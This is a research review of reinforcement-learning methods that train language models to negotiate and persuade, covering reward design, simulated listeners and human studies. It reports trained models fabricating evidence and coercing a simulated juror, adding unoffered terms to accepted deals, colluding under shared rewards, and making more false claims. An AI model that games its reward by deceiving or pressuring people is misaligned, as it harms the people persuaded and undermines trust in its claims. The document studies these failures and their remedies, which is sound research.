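The agent trained with a frozen Qwen model reached agreement with that model 89.7% of the time but with DeepSeek only 59.6%, which is good evidence that it had specialised. The evidence is weaker for the agent trained with DeepSeek. It did just as well with GLM-5.2, which was not used in its training, as with DeepSeek, and failed mainly against itself. Wang and colleagues treat that failure as another sign of specialisation, but two agents that rarely concede can reach deadlock even if neither depends on a particular partner.

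Replacing the frozen Qwen partner with DeepSeek improved the scores by more than 2 points. Training both sides added at most about 1 point more, but it did not use a large outside model as the partner, which could make it much cheaper.

Training both sides is unstable because a tactic that worked before the last update may fail against the partner's new policy. It can also lead to collusion. Wang and colleagues studied both problems in the car-sales task, where a sales agent asks a customer for permission to stay in touch on the messaging app WeChat. The customer is rewarded for behaving realistically, while the agent's reward depends mainly on getting permission. When the two shared a reward, they settled into routines that raised it without making the agent better at selling. An agent trained this way had a 38.0% success rate with new customers, compared with 89.6% for the full method.

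The remedy has several parts:

- **Separate learning:** Each side has its own model and reward, and learns only from the words it wrote.
- **Separate averages:** GRPO compares each side's reward only with that side's other rewards in the same scenario. The customer's rewards were typically more than twice the agent's, so a joint average would make most of the agent's conversations look like failures. With joint averages, success was 78.8%.
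- **Older partners:** In 30% of training rounds, one side faces an earlier version of the other, so it can't forget how to deal with old tactics.
- **A slower customer:** The customer updates half as often as the agent, and in smaller steps.

Without the last two measures, the agent's reward collapsed after about 25 updates and its messages became repetitive.

Practising with three frozen models did not work as a substitute. The agent trained this way succeeded 64.2% of the time, less often than with any single frozen partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that what it learned from the different partners interfered. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a small planner did better after practising with 40 simulated users.

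All these success rates count a customer as won if at least one of three calls succeeds. The published results imply that about 59% of individual calls succeeded with the full method, 53% with the best frozen partner and 30% after the supervised stage alone. Reinforcement learning also raised the agent's rate of false claims from 2.5% after the supervised stage to 8.5%, according to GPT-5.5, which checked the agent's statements against the information the agent had about the customer.

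### Whether to reward individual turns

Wang and colleagues gave turn-by-turn scores from an LLM judge a weight of 20% in the car-sales reward and the outcome 80%. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided turn-by-turn scores. Their seller's reward is

r = value of the deal − 0.05 × share of malformed turns − 0.05 × lateness

The value ranges from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for the best, and is −0.3 if there is no deal. Lateness is 0 for the first nine rounds, then rises to 1 in the twelfth and final round.

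They argue that scoring each turn requires either a judge or a rule about when to concede, and that either would build in a strategy the policy is supposed to discover. For example, rewarding every concession from the buyer may teach the seller to be stubborn, while rewarding a friendly response may teach it to give in. A rule that favours quick progress could also penalise a high opening demand that leads to a better deal ten turns later.

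Turn-level rewards are meant to identify which turns helped, and Hiraoka and colleagues' camera-sales policy learned much more slowly when it was rewarded only at the end of the conversation. Large language models seem to learn adequately from a final reward alone, at least in negotiations of about a dozen rounds, perhaps because they start with mostly sensible replies and can practise many complete conversations. But none of the four studies compared the two kinds of reward on the same task.

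Jiang and colleagues' method for training on logged conversations scores individual replies without requiring anyone to define a good reply. The score, Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after reply *a* if the current policy writes every later reply. GRPO uses this score to compare several candidate replies to the same message.

They prove that if a new policy's replies have at least as high an expected Q as the old policy's in every state, the new policy will earn at least as much expected reward over the whole conversation. If the new policy writes only the next reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected reward doesn't fall, by assumption. The same is true if the new policy also writes the reply after that, and so on to the end.

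The proof assumes that Q is accurate, but the estimates of Q are reliable only for the kinds of reply that the old policy tried. Henderson and colleagues' flight-booking policy failed for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking the deployed model to vary the tone and length of its replies, but the logs would then come from a different policy and need a more complicated correction. They start from a prompted, instruction-tuned model without a supervised stage, and report that repeated rounds beat other single-turn and multi-turn methods.

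### Larger sellers and unfamiliar buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations cover 7 to 10 contract terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, such as price, but may care about others to different degrees, so both can gain from a trade. Each seller negotiated 1,152 times with two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Seller's size | Before training | Lower learning rate, 104 updates | Tripled learning rate, 56 updates |
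|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the lower learning rate, the gain grew steadily with model size, and the smallest model's policy hardly changed, according to the training logs. At triple that rate, the smallest model improved too, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most. The effect of size alone is unclear because the two smallest models also have a different architecture from the others, and Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once.

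As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter model clearly beat both after training, but it had already matched them before.

The two larger sellers learned to state their terms immediately. At the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter model went from opening 2.4% of negotiations with specific terms to opening 76.6% that way. At least three quarters of the larger sellers' gains came from terms on which the two sides had opposite interests. At the lower rate, the buyer lost about 90% of what the seller gained, so the training mostly taught these sellers to take a bigger share. They could not walk away, and the no-deal penalty made even the worst contract better than failing to agree.

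Tabacof and Joglekar trained the sellers on eight kinds of contract and held out a ninth, a used-car contract, for testing. Only two of the eight trained sellers improved on the car contract by more than the margin of error. With 128 car negotiations per seller, the test could easily miss a small gain, but it provides little evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of deal. The 31-billion-parameter model at the tripled rate had the highest overall score, but it began 78.1% of its car negotiations by speaking as if it were the buyer.

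Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the smallest model's score to 0.473 but made its behaviour much worse. It scored 0.175 higher with GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as its training partners, than with Claude, compared with a gap of 0.051 before training. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 91.6% contained stray fragments of code, despite a KL penalty throughout training. The 31-billion-parameter seller had a larger KL divergence from its starting policy but none of these faults, so KL divergence alone is a poor warning sign.

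### Formal moves and dialogue acts

A formal move partly serves as a dialogue act. When Liu and colleagues' buyer writes a move to buy at $25, the program can record the offer without interpreting the sentence, just as He and colleagues' parser would record it as *counter(25)*. But He and colleagues' system chose the act first, and reinforcement learning didn't change how acts were put into words. Liu and colleagues' model writes the message before the move, and training changes both. Formal moves therefore make the reward easier to calculate but don't prevent training from making the language worse.

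Formal moves can also omit important information from the message. When the cologne seller said it couldn't go below $30, its formal move was only a rejection with no price, so the buyer learned the number from the message text.

In Wang and colleagues' car-sales task, the simulated customer chooses from a list of 14 dialogue acts, such as expressing a concern or hanging up. The final test uses a similar list to determine whether a call succeeded. Two people read 200 of the conversations, and each agreed with the recorded result in 92% of them.

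Tabacof and Joglekar's program keeps a running list of the proposed terms, and the final list determines the reward. During training, a seller could add terms to its ACCEPT move and close the deal on conditions the buyer had never offered. The final test ignored such additions, but the model trained at the tenfold rate still made them in 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers.

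## Rewarding a model for changing someone's opinion

A negotiated sale has a price and a donation has an amount, but nobody records a change of opinion unless a researcher asks about it. The reward is then usually

r = belief at the end − belief at the start

where belief is the listener's agreement with a claim, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. Most researchers have a language model play the listener and report its belief.

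### Persuading a rational listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its reward on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a receiver by choosing what information to reveal. The sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing information. The receiver knows the rule and uses Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs.

Suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are sound, and buyers will take any car that is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the dealer reveals which cars are sound, only those 30 sell. If the dealer instead commits to an inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, a car that passes is 50% likely to be sound, so all 60 sell. The dealer sells the extra 30 cars without lying, and the buyers know how lenient the inspection is.

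The buyers' average belief is still 0.3, though, because their belief is 0.5 for the 60 cars that pass and 0 for the other 40. It would be 0.3 under any rule the dealer chose. A sender therefore can't raise a rational receiver's average belief, and can gain only by moving beliefs across the points where decisions change.

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of debates and arguments. The receiver rated its support for a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the sender's reward was the increase in this rating. The sender was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with no supervised training on persuasion, and the receiver was a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the sender on about 2,700 cases, once with PPO and once with GRPO. The table gives the average gain after three rounds of conversation.

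| Receiver | Untrained sender | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

When the sender sent a single message, training raised its gain with the Llama receiver only from −0.01 to 0.03. After three rounds, the trained sender's gain was close to the 0.44 of an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but well below DeepSeek-R1's 1.27.

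The improvement carried over to receivers not used in training, more clearly to Mistral than to Qwen. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. The untrained sender moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained sender moved Llama. Mistral also can't be the theory's rational receiver, because if the seven answers correspond to evenly spaced beliefs, a sender can gain less than one point on average from a rational receiver that knows the sender's rule.

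Cheng and You report that 45 people who read 149 conversations generally found the Llama receiver's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. Nobody tested whether the trained senders could change a person's opinion.

### Three questions after every reply

If the listener's belief is measured only at the end of a conversation, the model gets a single reward, at the end. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, also estimate the belief after every turn. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to win agreement from a frozen 14-billion-parameter one. Each simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. In one scenario, a hospital executive must persuade a senior doctor to abandon a treatment protocol the doctor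 helped develop.

After each of the listener's replies, the program copies the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions, or probes. They ask the listener:

- whether the persuader has understood its worries
- whether the persuader is persuasive, for example by using suitable strategies
- whether it is more open to the proposal than before

The program reads the probabilities that the listener model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and calculates a score for each probe:

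s = p(yes) − p(no)

It then discards the copy, so the questions never enter the real conversation. The average of the three scores is the belief B, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for turn *t* is

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager wants the head of the laboratory to repeat an experiment before publishing it. After two messages, the three scores are −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, an average of −0.98. The manager then proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The scores become 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, an average of 0.45, so the reward for this message is (0.45 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.72.

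The turn rewards have a weight, λ, of 0.5, and they add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs because the intermediate beliefs cancel. The persuader therefore can't earn more by prolonging the conversation, whereas Hiraoka and colleagues' camera salesman could in principle. But the probes also give the persuader little reason to ask for a decision. Liu and colleagues add a terminal reward of 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. An LLM judge adds between −2 and 2 for the quality of the strategy.

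They tested each version on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen model | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on the decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the decision and the judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
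| Trained on the probes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained on all three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The probes probably helped because GRPO learns nothing from the terminal reward when all four attempts at a scenario earn the same one. This happened in 21.0% of these groups of four without the probes and 10.3% with them. In most of the tied groups with probes, the turn rewards still separated the attempts.

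The size of the benefit is less certain. The version without the probes was still improving quickly, with full acceptance rising from 21.7% to 35.8% between Liu and colleagues' two tests. More training might have narrowed the gap.

Doubling the weight of the probes to 1 lowered full acceptance to 30.0%, below the version without probes, even though the listeners' final belief was just as high as with PROBE-RPO.

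PROBE-RPO also worked with other listeners. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time, compared with 38% for the best untrained persuader. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 45% and 28%. The policy had therefore learned more than the quirks of one model, although all the listeners were language models following the same instructions about when to accept.

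Liu and colleagues prompted every persuader to "Diagnose first", and the judge's score rewards asking about concerns before proposing a plan. They nonetheless say that the policy learned to do this "without any explicit instruction about conversational phasing". The untrained model had the same prompt, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to use this advice effectively.

### Moving the probes without moving a person

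A persuader could raise the probe scores without getting any closer to agreement, even with a simulated listener. Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 messages by the kinds of move they contained and found that the moves' ranking by turn reward was unrelated to their ranking by eventual acceptance. Open questions about the listener's concerns had the highest turn rewards but no clear association with acceptance. Specifying who would do what, and when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher acceptance rate but had the lowest turn rewards. A persuader trained mainly on the probes could therefore learn to ask about the listener's concerns without ever settling the details of an agreement.

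The mismatch could be larger with people. A language model may rate a message as persuasive because it recognises a textbook technique, while a person may find the same technique irritating. None of the probes measures whether the listener feels pressured. The reward also doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so an invented statistic could work as well as a real one in resolving a simulated listener's concern. Liu and colleagues did not test their persuader with people.

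In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared how people and simulated listeners change their minds. GPT-5 argued with people, who rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each message. The researchers grouped 84 of these people by the pattern of their ratings. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending an average of 3.9 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 ended 43.7 points closer on average, typically moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back.

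Moore and colleagues used simulated listeners to compare GPT-5 with a program that only said, at every turn, that the claim was true, or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the listener moved 7.6 points further after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's belief stayed at about 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments but reached 0.92 after the repetition.

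A persuader rewarded for changing such a listener's opinion could learn to repeat itself, much as negotiators trained with compliant partners learned to repeat their demands. The simplest form of this should fail with the listeners in PROBE-RPO, because they are instructed to end the conversation after two turns that add nothing new.

Moore and colleagues built another listener that keeps explicit probabilities for the claim and a few related beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, formulas update the probabilities, and the language model writes the reply. The repeating program moved this listener 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders, it ranked second with the ordinary simulated listener and last with this one. A developer could therefore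 choose a different persuader depending on the simulator.

It is less clear that the new listener behaves like a person. An LLM judge gave its conversations a human-likeness score of 81, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulator. But when Moore and colleagues compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar ones, its average error was 0.143, barely below the ordinary simulator's 0.145. They tested the bare repetition only on simulated listeners, so any claim about how people would react to it is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

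Simulated listeners may also tolerate contradiction more than real people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users' next messages in chatbot conversations with simulated ones. When the assistant challenged the user's opinion, the amount of pushback changed far less in the main GPT simulator than in real users. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. A persuader trained with the main GPT simulator could learn that contradicting people has little downside.

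To avoid relying on a single listener, training can vary how the listener revises beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes using a different formula for this in each conversation. Some of the formulas distort Bayes' theorem, for example by giving the evidence too much or too little weight.

### Inventing evidence for a jury

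False claims are hard to count in an open debate because a persuader may bring in any fact. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence that isn't on the list is invented. The model being trained plays the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model plays a juror. After three exchanges, the reward is the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct format.

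With a sceptical juror who started at a probability of 0.1, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in the house-showing task that Abdulhai and colleagues used to study deception.

The tactics most strongly associated with conviction included inventing evidence, distorting evidence and pressuring the juror to change its belief. They also included logical appeals, so the prosecutor could earn reward honestly, but the reward did not favour honest tactics over dishonest ones.

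The models sometimes failed to identify claims they had invented. Wei and colleagues asked different versions whether the same invented claims were in the evidence, and later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did. Training the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at it, but barely changed how many dishonest or coercive tactics they used.

Wei and colleagues trained models to imitate 614 conversations generated by GPT-5.4-mini that contained no dishonest or coercive tactics. This supervised stage reduced the number of such tactics by 45.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only belief change, both models quickly returned to these tactics, although they still used fewer than models without the supervised stage.

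Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic in a conversation, so three kinds would cancel the reward for even the largest possible shift in belief. The table gives the changes after 200 training steps.

| Starting point | Tactics, 4 billion | Tactics, 8 billion | Belief shift, 4 billion | Belief shift, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
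| Original model | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| After imitating honest examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Here the supervised stage was useful, probably because it made honest arguments common enough for reinforcement learning to find the good ones. The penalty still made the smaller model less persuasive than training on belief change alone, which had raised the belief shift it produced by about 76%.

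Dishonest tactics fell less than coercive ones, perhaps partly because the penalty counts each kind of tactic only once per conversation. A prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can therefore invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalizing each invented claim would fix this. The same model also played the juror, detected the tactics for the penalty and counted them in the final test, so some of the measured improvement may come from tactics it failed to detect.

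### Choosing replies with data from real people

Researchers can measure belief change in people if they recruit enough of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

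Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from their first experiment to make two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

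| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

The 0.26-point gain from fine-tuning could easily be due to chance. Combining the methods gave no clear benefit beyond the sum of their separate effects, so the combination was about as persuasive as choosing replies without fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report whether the effects on accuracy also add up. If those effects do add up, the combination would be more persuasive and more accurate than the original models.

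One possible reason that imitating successful conversations failed is that some succeeded only because the person was easy to persuade. Copying the model's side of such a conversation teaches nothing useful. The gain in accuracy may have come from learning from a stronger model, since some of the conversations came from GPT-4o.

Choosing replies this way leaves the Llama model's parameters unchanged, so it keeps generating candidates with the same probabilities. Reinforcement learning would instead use the reward model's score to update the policy. The method is more like the rollouts that Lewis and colleagues used.

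Choosing among candidate replies instead of training the policy limits both the benefit and the risk. If the model writes an excellent reply only once in 100 attempts, that reply appears among 12 candidates about 11% of the time, however highly the reward model rates it. Reinforcement learning could make such replies common, but it could also push the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates, a problem Shi and colleagues had with their donation system. Hackenburg and colleagues' results therefore show that data on people's opinions can improve the choice of replies, but they don't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the same reward.

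The method made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from roughly 6 to 9 points. It added only about 0.6 points to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write candidates that are more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive models in these experiments made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or providing facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Using the reward model to choose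 replies also added about one claim per conversation.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. This is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

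Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the Old Bailey trials, by contrast, invented evidence was among the tactics that worked best on a simulated juror.

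Even so, rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs would not discourage false claims if they persuade as well as true ones, and it could lead to more false claims if they are easier to produce. A designer who wants accuracy has to reward it separately, and the results for supervised fine-tuning suggest that the choice of training conversations can also help.

### Beating experts with a prompt

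*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The people had cash incentives, and the debaters chose the issues and prepared for them.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
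| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

They also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Canvassers normally speak to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. The £1 bonus was also a small sum.

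Hackenburg and colleagues told general-purpose models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how to persuade, and describe no training for it. For political issues they reused the instruction to provide information, which had worked best in the earlier experiments. For donations they told Claude to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. To show that its training was worthwhile, a persuader trained by reinforcement learning would therefore have to beat a prompted general-purpose model, not just its own untrained version.

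Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

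Most of the persuasion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A reward calculated at the end of a conversation would give a policy full credit for changes of opinion that mostly don't last.
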